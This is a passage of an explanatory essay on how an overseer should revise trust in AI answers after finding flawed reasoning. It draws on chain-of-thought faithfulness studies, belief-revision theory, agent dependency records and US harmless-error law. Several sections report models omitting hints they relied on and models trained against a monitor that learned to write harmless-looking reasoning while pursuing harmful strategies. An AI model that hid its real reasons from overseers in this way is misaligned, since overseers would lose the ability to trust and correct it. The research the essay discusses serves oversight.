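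If she has the raw trace, she can also restart the model from different points in it, as she would to test a faulty step, and find where the hint took effect. Macar and colleagues point out that a hint might produce one plainly illogical step, which the model would reject if it hadn't seen the hint, or it might slightly bias many steps. A second checker who hasn't seen the hint has a good chance of noticing the illogical step but may find nothing wrong with the slightly biased ones.

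### What does an omission show?

Researchers disagree about how much these findings weaken the chain of thought as evidence. Barez and colleagues conclude that it doesn't explain the model. They require an explanation to be sound, to affect the answer and to disclose every relevant factor that affected it. They argue that a language model works out an answer along many routes at once, and that a single chain of thought can describe at most one of them. They are worried because people already rely on these texts as explanations. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

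They consider a defence of unfaithful explanations. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training and then explain it from textbook medicine, and that explanation would still help a doctor check the diagnosis. They reply that doctors may come to trust the explanation too much, and that it could hide a bias in how the model really chooses.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text about a large computation must leave things out. In their hint tests on three small models, the explanations for at least 80 per cent of hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. They then replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one setting 60 per cent, so the written reasoning had helped to produce those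 answers even though it did not mention the hint.

They also sampled each question many times to see whether the models would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts on close to 90 per cent of questions. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern, extra attempts hardly helped. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of attempts would match Gemma's result. An overseer usually has one trace, and it would probably not mention the hint. But she can ask for another 15 and search them for influences that the first one left out.

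METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model needs for complicated thinking, rather than as a report on that thinking. The clues it gave models ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that a model had to work through in writing. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written work, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

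This result uses a relaxed standard. In METR's illustration, the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. It gives a false source for the numbers, but a reader can see that they have nothing to do with the original question. A detector model identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. Even with simple clues, it identified 99 per cent on average.

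Those rates may not carry over to an overseer's work. The questions were too hard for the models, so an answer taken from a clue came without a real solution, which a detector can pick up. Copying an answer to an easy question would leave a smaller gap in the reasoning. The models also ignored many of the clues by default, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues. And if copying is rare, most flags will be false alarms. If one answer in a hundred were copied, only about a fifth of the detector's flags would be correct.

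Barez and colleagues are right that an overseer can't take the text as a full account of why the model gave its answer. METR's results don't contradict this, but they show that the text can still reveal a hidden influence when the model has to work to use it. Using a professor's opinion takes no work, so in that case the overseer should rely least on the written reasoning and most on removing the influence. Whether the omission counts as "unfaithful" or "incomplete" makes no difference to her credence in a single answer. If the model copied the answer from a note that is right half the time, her credence should be 0.5.

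### When to trust the system less

One misleading account is weak evidence against a system's other answers, because models so often leave things out of their explanations. The 36 + 59 case is a reason to stop believing Claude 3.5 Haiku's descriptions of how it does arithmetic, but not to recheck all its sums. It also doesn't show that the model meant to deceive, since it may have had no access to its own method.

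An overseer should trust the whole system less if the hidden cause probably affects other answers and makes them less reliable. Suppose a model recommends job applicants, and 10 of its 50 recommendations change when the overseer swaps the applicants' surnames, although the reasoning for those ten looked fair. She should then recheck the rest, even where the reasoning looks fair.

A hidden cause can also inflate a system's record without making any answer wrong. The models METR tested used a clue to correctly answer questions that they had failed ten times out of ten without it. Someone who saw only the answers and a plausible derivation would think the models could solve such problems. She could still rely on those answers, but she could not use the record to predict how the models would do on the next problem, which might come without a clue. An overseer should find out whether the test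 behind a model's record contained anything that gave away the answers.

Sometimes the stated reasoning omits a fact that would have led the overseer to stop the model, even though its answer was right. For example, one of the hints in Anthropic's tests tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to a system and gives it the correct answer. If a model uses such information and presents the result as its own work, an overseer who finds out learns that she missed something important by relying on the stated reasoning. She should rely less on that reasoning when checking the model's other answers.

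Training can make such omissions more common. Barez and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. In Chen and colleagues' study, according to Young, models that came to exploit hints more during training mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in one training run, and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. An overseer should ask the developer whether training penalised the model for writing suspicious statements before she treats their absence as reassuring.

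## What do theories of belief revision say when a justification fails?

When an overseer finds a flaw in an AI's reasoning, she may have already used the answer to reach other conclusions and acted on some of them. She has to work out what else to give up. Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when programs drew long chains of conclusions from assumptions that might be wrong. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) was an influential solution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists it among the origins of belief revision, the formal study of how beliefs should change.

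### A network of reasons

Doyle's system runs alongside a program that does the reasoning, and records why that program holds each belief. Each belief is a node in a network and has a list of justifications, each of which names the other nodes that together support it. The system marks a node "in", meaning believed, while at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" when none is. A justification can also require some other node to be out, so the system can record a belief that stands unless there is evidence against it, such as "the calculation is sound, provided nobody has confirmed an error in it".

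Suppose a shop asks a model how many heaters it will sell in January, and the model calculates 900. The overseer orders 900 heaters and books a lorry to collect them. She also decides to keep a second warehouse open, both to store the heaters and because a tenant has paid to store furniture there. Either reason would be enough. She then confirms a checker's report that the model counted returned heaters as sales.

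| Node | Justifications | Before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The model's calculation is sound | No confirmed error | In | Out |
| B. The shop will sell about 900 heaters | A | In | Out |
| C. Order 900 heaters | B | In | Out |
| D. Book a lorry to collect them | C | In | Out |
| E. A tenant has paid for storage | None needed (a premise) | In | In |
| F. Keep the second warehouse open | B, or separately E | In | In |

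The confirmed error invalidates the only justification for A, so the system marks A out and looks for the nodes that rely on it. B has no other justification, so it goes out too, followed by C and then D. F loses the justification that ran through B, but E still supports it, so the warehouse stays open.

Marking B out doesn't mean that the shop will sell some other number of heaters. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, warns against confusing a lack of belief in a statement with belief in its negation. The network therefore treats the error as an undercutting defeater and avoids the fallacy fallacy. If the error turns out to be a false alarm because the sales figures didn't include the returns after all, the overseer withdraws it, and A, B, C and D come back in without anyone repeating the reasoning.

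Doyle's system also has to prevent beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose a purchasing agent reads the shop's records and reports that demand must be about 900, because that is how many heaters the shop has ordered. If the order counted as a reason for the forecast, B and C would support each other, and both would survive the failure of the calculation that produced them. The system therefore accepts a node only if its support can be traced back without circularity. This matters more when AI systems read one another's output, because the overseer can mistake a repeated error for confirmation.

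### Keeping several sets of assumptions

Doyle's network represents one state of belief at a time. To find out what would happen if the tenant left, the overseer would have to mark E out, let the changes spread, and then reverse them. De Kleer's version instead labels each statement with every set of assumptions from which it follows. Let S be the assumption that the model's calculation is sound and T the assumption that the tenant has paid:

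- The forecast, the order and the lorry each have the label {S}.
- Keeping the warehouse open has two sets in its label, {S} and {T}.

To find which conclusions still have support without S, the program ignores every set that contains S. The order then has no support, but {T} still supports the warehouse. If the booking also depended on the assumption H, that the haulier is free, its label would be {S, H}, and losing either assumption would remove its support.

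The labels also let the program keep incompatible answers. Suppose a second model forecasts 400 heaters, on the assumption R that its calculation is sound. The shop can't sell both about 900 and about 400, so the program records {S, R} as a "nogood", a combination of assumptions that cannot hold together. It keeps the forecast of 900 under {S} and 400 under {R}. Doyle's system maintains a single consistent set of beliefs, so it would have to give up one of the assumptions. With de Kleer's labels, the overseer can compare what she would do under each forecast before she decides which model to trust.

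De Kleer wanted this for diagnosing faulty electronic circuits. The program assumes that each component works, and when its predictions conflict with the measurements, at least one of the assumptions behind those predictions must be false. The drawback is that the number of possible sets of assumptions doubles with each new assumption, so ten assumptions can form 1,024 sets, although most statements will depend on only a few of them.

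### Giving up as little as possible

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a very different theory in 1985, called AGM after their initials. It keeps no record of reasons. A person's beliefs form a logically closed set K, meaning that it contains everything its members imply. To stop believing p without coming to believe that p is false, the person "contracts" K by p, written K ÷ p. If other beliefs in K together imply p, at least one of them must go too. She chooses among them by how readily she would give up each, and gives up no more than she must.

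In the heater example, AGM allows the overseer to stop believing that the calculation is sound and still believe that the shop will sell 900 heaters. The forecast is consistent with a faulty calculation, so logic alone doesn't force her to drop the forecast. Hansson's *Coherentist Contraction* shows with an example how odd this can be. Hansson believes that he posted a letter to a colleague in Buenos Aires and that the colleague has read it. If he stopped believing that he had posted the letter, he could still believe without contradiction that the colleague had read it, but he would need another explanation for how it got there.

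A second problem concerns what happens when a person takes a belief back. AGM's recovery postulate is

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

where "+ p" means adding p and everything that then follows. In words, someone who gives up p and later accepts it again must get back all her original beliefs.

Hansson's best-known counterexample to the recovery postulate is about a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When a friend tells him that the book is a novel, he gives up the belief that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. The postulate requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only source for that was the novel.

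This happens because K is logically closed. While the reader believed that Cleopatra had a son, K also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from that belief. The conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so he can keep it when he stops believing that she had one, and a theory that gives up as little as possible keeps it. When he then learns that she did have a child, the conditional again implies that she had a son, and a matching one implies that she had a daughter.

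Hansson instead uses a belief base, which contains only the beliefs that a person holds in their own right. The reader's base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", and he derives everything else from these when he needs it. The conditional was never in the base, so it disappears when he gives up the two beliefs that implied it. If he then learns that Cleopatra had a child, he doesn't regain the belief that she had a son and a daughter, so recovery fails, as it should. An AI's answer with an invented source is like the novel. If a report says that clinics in Leeds and York have seen a side effect, and the report's source turns out not to exist, later news that some clinic has seen it is no reason to believe that the clinic was in Leeds or York.

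*From Doyle to AGM*, a 2026 survey, reports that nobody has found a widely accepted weaker version of recovery. It also lists two other criticisms that matter to an overseer. Logically closed sets are infinite, so no real person or program can store one. And AGM requires accepting all new information, so an overseer who followed it would have to accept every error a checker reported, including false alarms.

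### Karen and the wrong test results

Doyle's system is a foundations theory, on which a person should hold a belief only while she has a satisfactory justification for it. AGM is usually considered a coherence theory, on which the origin of a belief doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the others. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman tested both kinds of theory on the example of a student named Karen.

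Karen receives aptitude test results showing that she is gifted in science and music but not in history or philosophy. That fits her good marks in physics and bad marks in philosophy, but she has also done well in history and badly in music. She concludes that the history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music, and decides to take more music and no more history. Some days later she learns that the report gave someone else's results and that her own have been lost.

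On a foundations theory, Karen should give up everything that rested on the report, including her explanations of her marks and her plans. On a coherence theory, she can keep most of it because her remaining beliefs fit together well: an easy course would explain how someone with little talent for history got a good mark. Harman grants that the foundations theory's verdict sounds right. But people in experiments often go on believing things after learning that the evidence was worthless, and he thinks this is because they don't remember which beliefs came from which evidence. Few people could say where they learned most of what they know. If people were justified in a belief only while they kept track of their reasons for it, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything, which Harman considers absurd.

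He therefore proposes the weaker rule that people should drop a belief when they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good, but not merely because they can't recall any reasons. Karen should give up her low opinion of her talent for history if she realises that it came from the report, but she may keep it if she has forgotten where it came from.

*Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram, 1991) describes the general pattern, which is to argue that one of two methods for revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. A foundationalist can reply that the difficulty excuses Karen for keeping a belief whose source she has forgotten, but forgetting the source gives her no evidence about her talent for history. The difficulty also depends on human memory, and a company that keeps logs can look up what a decision was based on.

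Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further and argue that a theory can work only if it takes into account the arguments behind a person's beliefs, as well as the beliefs and the logical relations between them. Suppose two overseers both believe that the heater calculation is sound, that the model is usually right, and that the shop will sell 900 heaters. One accepted the forecast because she followed the calculation. The other never read it and relied on the model's record. Although they hold the same beliefs, an error in the calculation removes only the first overseer's reason for accepting the forecast.

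A defender of AGM could answer that the first overseer should be more willing to give up the forecast, but her ranking of beliefs would then have to include the information about reasons that the theory was supposed to do without. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, argued that keeping such a ranking up to date would take at least as much work as maintaining the reasons themselves. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* reports a proof that the two kinds of theory are mathematically equivalent. The choice between them is therefore partly practical, and a list of reasons is easier to use than a ranking for someone who has to explain to a colleague why the order was cancelled but the warehouse stayed open.

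### What the two theories mean for an overseer

An overseer who accepted an answer because of its argument loses that justification when the argument fails. If she also knows that the model is usually right about such questions, she can add this as a separate justification that doesn't depend on the argument. The answer would then stay "in" (still believed) in Doyle's network.

This is too generous, because a confirmed error usually lowers confidence below the model's overall record, and a node can only be in or out. The overseer can partly account for this by writing the justification as "the model is usually right about such questions, provided nobody has confirmed a serious error in its reasoning". The exception would cover a wrong formula but not a misspelt name. She can then use the network to find which conclusions to reopen, but she still needs probabilities to decide how much to believe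 each one.

Harman's rule is most useful when the reasons for a belief are already lost. A hospital may have adopted a guideline three years ago without recording whether an AI's summary of the research influenced it. If that summary turns out to be flawed, suspending every guideline of uncertain origin would do more harm than good. The hospital can reasonably keep the guideline until someone finds evidence that it came from the summary. But this doesn't justify failing to record an AI's influence in future. One flawed answer can enter hundreds of decisions, and logging its use takes far less work than investigating all of them later.

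### When the recorded reason is not the real one

This bookkeeping assumes that the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the conclusion, but a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. Suppose the model took the figure of 900 from a note by the sales director and then wrote a calculation that led there. The network lists only the calculation, so it keeps the forecast even if the director withdraws the note it came from. If someone finds an error in the calculation, the network drops the forecast, although the director may have had good grounds for it.

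How much this matters depends on why the overseer accepted the answer. If she checked the calculation herself and it is sound, her record is accurate no matter where the model got the figure. If she accepted the answer because she trusted the model to be reliable, her record should include anything that might affect that reliability, including the director's note. She should therefore write down her own reason for accepting the answer rather than copy the model's reasons for giving it.

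An overseer can also be wrong about her own reasons for accepting a conclusion. If she already expected a figure of about 900, she may believe that the calculation convinced her when she would have accepted the figure without it. It helps if, before reading the argument, she records what she would believe given only the model's conclusion.

A record can also stop supporting a conclusion while remaining true. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), on when it is justified to rely on an AI system, gives the example of a draft that passes a check and is later edited. The earlier draft still passed, but this no longer shows that the edited draft is ready. An overseer therefore has to check separately where a claim came from and whether it still supports the decision.

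### Dependency records for AI agents

Several groups have built records like Doyle's for AI agents that store what they learn in one session and use it in later ones. One such system, *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), marks a memory as out of date when new evidence replaces it, then follows the recorded links to whatever depended on it. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system also reconsiders its restaurant suggestions, but it keeps the old address for questions about the past. In a test with 300 questions, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when the system no longer followed these links, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers gave the system the correct links from the start, so the test only shows what a good record can do once it exists.

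Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, measured what happens when a model has to write the record of what each decision depends on. In 120 artificial workflows, such as choosing suppliers or scheduling jobs, an agent looked up the facts it wanted and made a plan. A model then listed the facts and earlier decisions behind each decision. The facts changed four times, and each time a model reworked only the decisions that were affected, according to the list. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right.

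| How the plan was updated | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Rework every decision | 99.4% | 100% |
| Rework the decisions picked out by the model's own record | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Rework the decisions picked out by a verified record | 98.0% | 100% |

The models' records contained almost no false dependencies, but Luna's left out about 5 per cent of the real ones and Sol's about 18 per cent. An agent that finds supplier A suitable has no need to read about suppliers B and C, so they don't appear in its record, and the record is no help in finding a replacement when A later becomes unsuitable. Sol, the stronger model, opened fewer of the relevant files than Luna, which may be why its record was less useful. Its reasons for the original decision were real and sufficient, but they didn't cover what would matter after a change.

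Missing dependencies did far more damage than false ones. In a subset of 30 workflows, deleting about 30 per cent of the recorded dependencies left no plan correct with either model. Adding a false dependency to every decision didn't reduce accuracy, but it made the models review nine or ten decisions per update instead of five or six. An overseer who isn't sure whether a decision rested on an AI's answer should therefore record that it did.

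She might not need the record if she can afford to redo everything. Selective updating cut the total cost by only 3 per cent with Luna and 10 per cent with Sol, because writing the record also costs money. Showing the record-writing model a directory of all available files brought Sol to 100 per cent on 60 new workflows, with a saving of 4 per cent, but Luna reached only 84.8 per cent. The plans were small and had explicit rules. Redoing everything would cost a large organisation more, and it could not redo some of its decisions.

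### Testing whether a dependency is real

Another system, StateGraph (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*), tests each suspected dependency before recording it. It uses a model to judge whether a conclusion would still hold if one premise failed and all the other evidence stayed the same. If the conclusion would fail, the dependency is strict. If the premise contributes to the conclusion but the conclusion would hold without it, the dependency is weak. When a premise later fails, the system drops a conclusion only if the dependency was strict and no independent support remains.

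The researchers tested this on 50 cases they had written themselves. The table shows the results of removing parts of the system. The first score combines the share of affected conclusions that the system found with the share of dropped conclusions that were really affected.

| Version of StateGraph | Score for finding affected conclusions | Conclusions wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5 | 5.2% |
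| Without the test of each dependency | 65.9 | 19.0% |
| Without the search for other support | 68.2 | 21.0% |
| Without following chains of dependencies | 45.6 | 7.0% |

Both of Doyle's main ideas seem to matter here: following the consequences of a failure, and looking for other support before dropping anything. But the system's record of dependencies was still poor. It considered only 62.5 per cent of the true dependencies as candidates, so it could not record the rest. The same model also proposed the dependencies, tested them and looked for other support, so a mistake at one stage could recur at the next, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

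Asking a model what it would conclude without a premise is also different from removing the premise. If the model copied the director's note but can't detect that it did, it may answer, without any deception, that the forecast would stand without the note. For an important decision, the overseer can delete the note, have the model make the forecast again, and record the result.

*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) proposes a record for a whole organisation, adapted from Doyle's. By default, a language model would label whether one statement supports or contradicts another. Such a label can show that a document supports a decision, but not that anyone relied on the document when making it. The proposal leaves out Doyle's option of resting a belief on the absence of something, so anyone who wants to rely on there being no competing bid would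 have to enter that as a statement. Similarly, an overseer would record "I checked the calculation and found no error", which someone can later question, instead of treating the lack of a reported error as a sign of a check that may not have taken place.

### Agents that keep everything or nothing

An agent with no record of what depends on what has to treat all its memories the same way. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that leave a team and return after their teammates have changed the plans. An agent that kept all its old memories acted on outdated ones. In a test where half the cases involved memories that were still valid, an agent that started afresh rejected all the outdated information but had none of the valid information. The TRACE method checks each memory against what changed while the agent was away. Depending on the model, it made 93 to 98 per cent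 of the valid information available and rejected 98 to 99 per cent of the outdated information.

TRACE brought no consistent benefit when the updates explicitly marked the facts they replaced. It helped most when a change removed the basis for a memory that nobody had mentioned, as when a new destination makes a saved train recommendation useless. Finding these cases took about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. A system that worked out the consequences of each change as it happened was more accurate still, but used four times as many tokens as TRACE.

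Models also have trouble when they are given all the evidence. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on choosing a candidate. The rule was to take whoever had priority, or the highest scorer if nobody did. Every model first chose the right candidate, B, who had priority. The researchers then withdrew that priority. The models correctly switched 93.1 per cent of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept B only 46.7 per cent of the time when B had the highest score.

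The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B. In some explanations, they excluded B and compared only the other two candidates. Accuracy in these cases rose to 74.5 per cent when the models wrote out a short chain of thought. The same weakness appeared in two sets of logic problems. For five of the models, an instruction to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the candidate task, but by only 3.2 on average across four tasks. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Still, an overseer who has a model update a set of conclusions after an error should check the conclusions it dropped as well as those it kept.

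## When do appeal courts keep a decision despite an error in reaching it?

American appeal courts often find a mistake in a trial but let the verdict stand, calling the mistake a harmless error. Appeal judges read the trial record instead of hearing the witnesses again. They decide whether the trial judge broke a legal rule and, if so, whether the mistake matters enough to throw out the verdict, which usually means a new trial.

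Congress told the federal courts to work this way in 1919, after years of complaints that they reversed convictions over minor errors. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), criminal trials in many places had become a game in which lawyers tried to get errors into the record, won a new trial, and then did the same thing again.

### Four tests and who has to prove what

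In *Kotteakos*, a broker named Simon Brown used false applications to get clients government-insured home-improvement loans. Brown dealt with at least eight unconnected groups of clients, but prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy. The trial judge wrongly told the jurors to treat the case as one conspiracy and let them use any member's acts as evidence against all the others. The jurors convicted seven defendants. The first appeal court agreed that the judge was wrong but upheld the convictions, partly because the defendants were so obviously guilty.

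The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that appeal judges should ask what effect the error had on the jury, not whether the jury reached the right verdict. They should uphold the verdict only if they can say "with fair assurance" that the error didn't substantially sway it. It isn't enough that the rest of the evidence would support a conviction. If the judges remain in grave doubt, they must reverse.

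The Court found the same kind of error harmless in *Berger v. United States* (1935), where prosecutors had charged one counterfeiting conspiracy and proved two. That case involved four people, whereas jurors considering eight groups and 13 defendants could much more easily have held one group's crimes against another.

Courts use a stricter test when an error violates the Constitution. At the trial of Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale, the prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that the defendants' refusal to testify pointed to guilt, although the Constitution gave them a right to stay silent. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. California* (1967) that a conviction after such an error can stand only if the state shows beyond a reasonable doubt that the error didn't contribute to the verdict, and that California had not shown this.

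A state can't meet that burden just by pointing to other evidence. In *Satterwhite v. Texas*, a 1988 death penalty case, a psychiatrist improperly testified that the defendant would be dangerous in future. The Texas court called the error harmless because the remaining evidence was enough to support the same finding. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because jurors can have enough other evidence and still rely on the psychiatrist.

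Courts more readily keep the original decision in two other settings. One is when a prisoner who has lost the ordinary appeals asks a federal court to review a state conviction. In *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the federal court should then overturn the conviction only if the error had a "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the verdict. The other is when someone challenges a government agency's decision. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a veteran had claimed benefits for blindness in one eye, and the Department of Veterans Affairs hadn't told him, as the law required, which evidence he had to supply and which it would obtain. He lost because the Court held that the person challenging an agency's decision must normally show that the error did harm.

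| Case | Setting | When the decision stands | Who loses if the effect is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kotteakos* | Ordinary legal error in a federal criminal trial | There is fair assurance that the error didn't substantially sway the jury | The prosecution, unless the error is merely technical |
| *Chapman* | Constitutional error, on a first appeal | Beyond a reasonable doubt, the error didn't contribute to the verdict | The prosecution |
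| *Brecht* | Constitutional error, after the ordinary appeals have ended | The error had no substantial and injurious effect | The state, if the judge is in grave doubt |
| *Sanders* | Error by a government agency, or in a civil case | The challenger hasn't shown harm | The challenger |

The last column matters because judges often can't tell what an error did. A small change in wording can shift the burden. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, acknowledged that it had restated the *Kotteakos* test inconsistently, seeming to ask in some cases whether the error "highly probably" affected the verdict and in others whether there was fair assurance that it had not. Judges who think there is an even chance that an error swayed the jury would uphold the verdict under the first wording and reverse it under the second.

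An overseer also needs a rule for errors whose effect she can't determine. She could adapt one from the committee report behind the 1919 law, which the Court quoted in *Kotteakos*. If an error is technical, the person who wants a new trial must show that it did harm, but if it would naturally do harm, the side relying on the verdict must show that it didn't. By analogy, someone who wants to discard an AI's answer over a misspelt name should have to explain why the name matters, while someone who wants to keep an answer despite a wrong formula should have to show that the formula made no difference.

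### Influence on the verdict and the result of a sound trial

Courts can easily confuse whether an error influenced the decision with whether a trial without the error would have ended the same way. In *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), the judge at Sullivan's murder trial had given the jury an unconstitutional definition of reasonable doubt, and the Louisiana courts called the error harmless. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that an appeal court must ask whether the verdict this jury gave "was surely unattributable to the error", not whether a jury would surely have convicted in a trial without it. Judges who asked the second question would be finding the defendant guilty themselves, and the Constitution leaves that decision to a jury.

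Six years later, in *Neder v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court asked almost exactly the question that Scalia had ruled out. A Florida property developer had left more than $5 million of income off his tax returns. To convict him of filing a false return, the jury had to find that the omission was "material", meaning roughly that it could influence the tax authorities. The trial judge decided this point himself and told the jurors not to consider it, so they never made a finding that the law required.

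The Court still upheld the tax convictions, because it was clear beyond a reasonable doubt that a rational jury would have found the omission material. Neder hadn't disputed the point at trial and didn't claim to have evidence about it. A new trial would have gone over other issues, on which the first jury had received correct instructions. The Court added that such an error would not be harmless if the defendant had contested the missing point with enough evidence to support a finding in his favour. Scalia dissented and warned that judges might next order juries to convict.

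The answers can differ. Suppose a man is on trial for stealing from a warehouse. A clear video shows his face as he loads boxes into a van, police found the boxes in his garage the next morning, and his lawyer disputes neither fact. The judge wrongly lets an expert match a shoe print to the man using a discredited method. While deliberating, the jury sends the judge a note: "The shoe print convinces all of us. Do we still need to discuss the video?" The judge says no, and the jury convicts ten minutes later.

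The shoe print clearly influenced the verdict, so a court that followed *Sullivan* would reverse it. But any rational jury would have convicted on the video and the boxes, so a court that applied *Neder* would uphold it. Real records are rarely this clear, because American juries don't usually explain their verdicts and jurors generally can't testify afterwards about how they reached them. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in his separate opinion in *Sullivan* that judges reviewing an error always speculate to some extent about what led to the verdict.

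The Court has never overruled *Sullivan*, although it said in *Neder* that part of *Sullivan*'s reasoning didn't fit other decisions. An overseer can use the two questions for different purposes. Suppose a model rejects a bridge design because it applied the wrong wind formula, and the design also uses bolts that are plainly too weak. The error produced the rejection, so the overseer shouldn't trust the model's next wind calculation. But she should keep the rejection, because a sound review would have rejected the design for its weak bolts.

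She can also get evidence that a court can't, by restarting the trace several times from just before the faulty step and from just after it. The restarts from before the step show what the model usually concludes when the error isn't already in the trace. Some of them may repeat the error, so they don't quite show what a sound process would conclude.

### Errors that always require a new trial

Some errors lead to a new trial however strong the evidence is. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Supreme Court set out the modern distinction between these errors and ones that can be harmless. While in prison for another crime, Fulminante had confessed to a murder to Anthony Sarivola, an inmate who was secretly an informant and had offered to protect him from other prisoners. According to the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the Arizona Supreme Court held that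 the confession was coerced and that, under existing precedent, using a coerced confession at trial could never be a harmless error.

A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court decided that admitting a coerced confession can be a harmless error, but that admitting Fulminante's confession to Sarivola wasn't. Fulminante had also confessed to Sarivola's wife after his release from prison, and the state argued that her evidence was enough. The Court replied that jurors might not have believed her if they hadn't heard about the first confession. An overseer can make the same mistake as the state if she counts a second argument in an AI's reasoning trace as independent support when she finds it convincing only because of the first.

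The Court called a coerced confession a "trial error", meaning an error made while the two sides present their cases, which judges can therefore weigh against the other evidence. A "structural" error affects the framework of the whole trial. In *Neder*, the Court listed the few errors it had put in this category, including trial before a biased judge, complete denial of a lawyer, a trial closed to the public and racial discrimination in choosing a grand jury. Nobody can work out what a biased judge changed, because the bias may have affected every ruling.

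The faulty definition of reasonable doubt in *Sullivan* is also a structural error, because it led the jury to use the wrong standard for every finding. An appeal court normally asks whether the jury's sound findings are enough to support the verdict, but in *Sullivan* there were none. An overseer is in the same position if a hospital gives an AI model the wrong patient's scans. The model's conclusion that a tumour is benign may happen to be true of the right patient, but every step in the trace is about someone else. The overseer should start again with the correct scans rather than try to separate the good steps from the bad.

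### The right result for the wrong reason

An appeal court can keep a decision even if the lower court gave the wrong reason for it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), a shareholder had received extra shares as a dividend and sold them back to the company. The tax commissioner billed him for more tax because the company had redeemed a stock dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals rejected that reason but upheld the bill because the dividend had changed his share of the company. The Supreme Court rejected the Board's reason too, but held that the money from the sale was taxable because the shares had cost him nothing.

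The bill stood, although two reasons given for it were wrong, because the Court could supply a correct one. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that an appeal court must uphold a correct decision even if the lower court "gave a wrong reason". But a new reason for an old conclusion needs its own check. Nobody had raised this one before the Board, so Gowran hadn't had a chance to bring evidence against it, and the Court let him apply to present more facts.

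Florida lawyers call this the "tipsy coachman" rule. According to Dodson Parker's *Standards to Review, Part 4*, the name comes from *Lee v. Porter*, an 1879 Georgia decision. The court observed that the human mind often finds the truth when "wholly unable to find the way that leads to it", and quoted four lines by Oliver Goldsmith about a man whose conduct is right although his argument is wrong. In the last line, the coachman is drunk but the carriage gets home anyway. Most American courts follow the rule without using the name, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Tipsy Coachman Rule" (in Florida)* points out.

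*The Butler Tetralogy*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, explains that a court can uphold a decision under the rule only if the case record contains a legal theory or principle that supports the result. It isn't enough for the decision to look right. Similarly, an overseer can't replace an AI's failed argument with a feeling that its answer looks right.

### When an agency's own reasons must hold up

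Courts treat government agencies differently. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud, but refused to let them exchange those shares for new stock on the same terms as everyone else. It based this on rules of fairness that courts had developed for trustees.

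The Supreme Court found that those rules didn't forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers then argued that its experience of company reorganisations justified the order anyway. The Court agreed that the Commission might have the power to make such an order for that reason, but the Commission hadn't given that reason when it decided. A court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds that the agency relied on, so the Court sent the case back.

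Justice Felix Frankfurter explained why this doesn't conflict with *Gowran*. If a lower court has reached the right result and the appeal court can supply the correct legal reason, sending the case back would waste time. But Congress had given the Commission, not the courts, the job of judging what was fair to investors. If a court upheld the order on a ground the Commission hadn't considered, it would be making the Commission's judgment for it. Similarly, an appeal court can't make a finding that only a jury may make.

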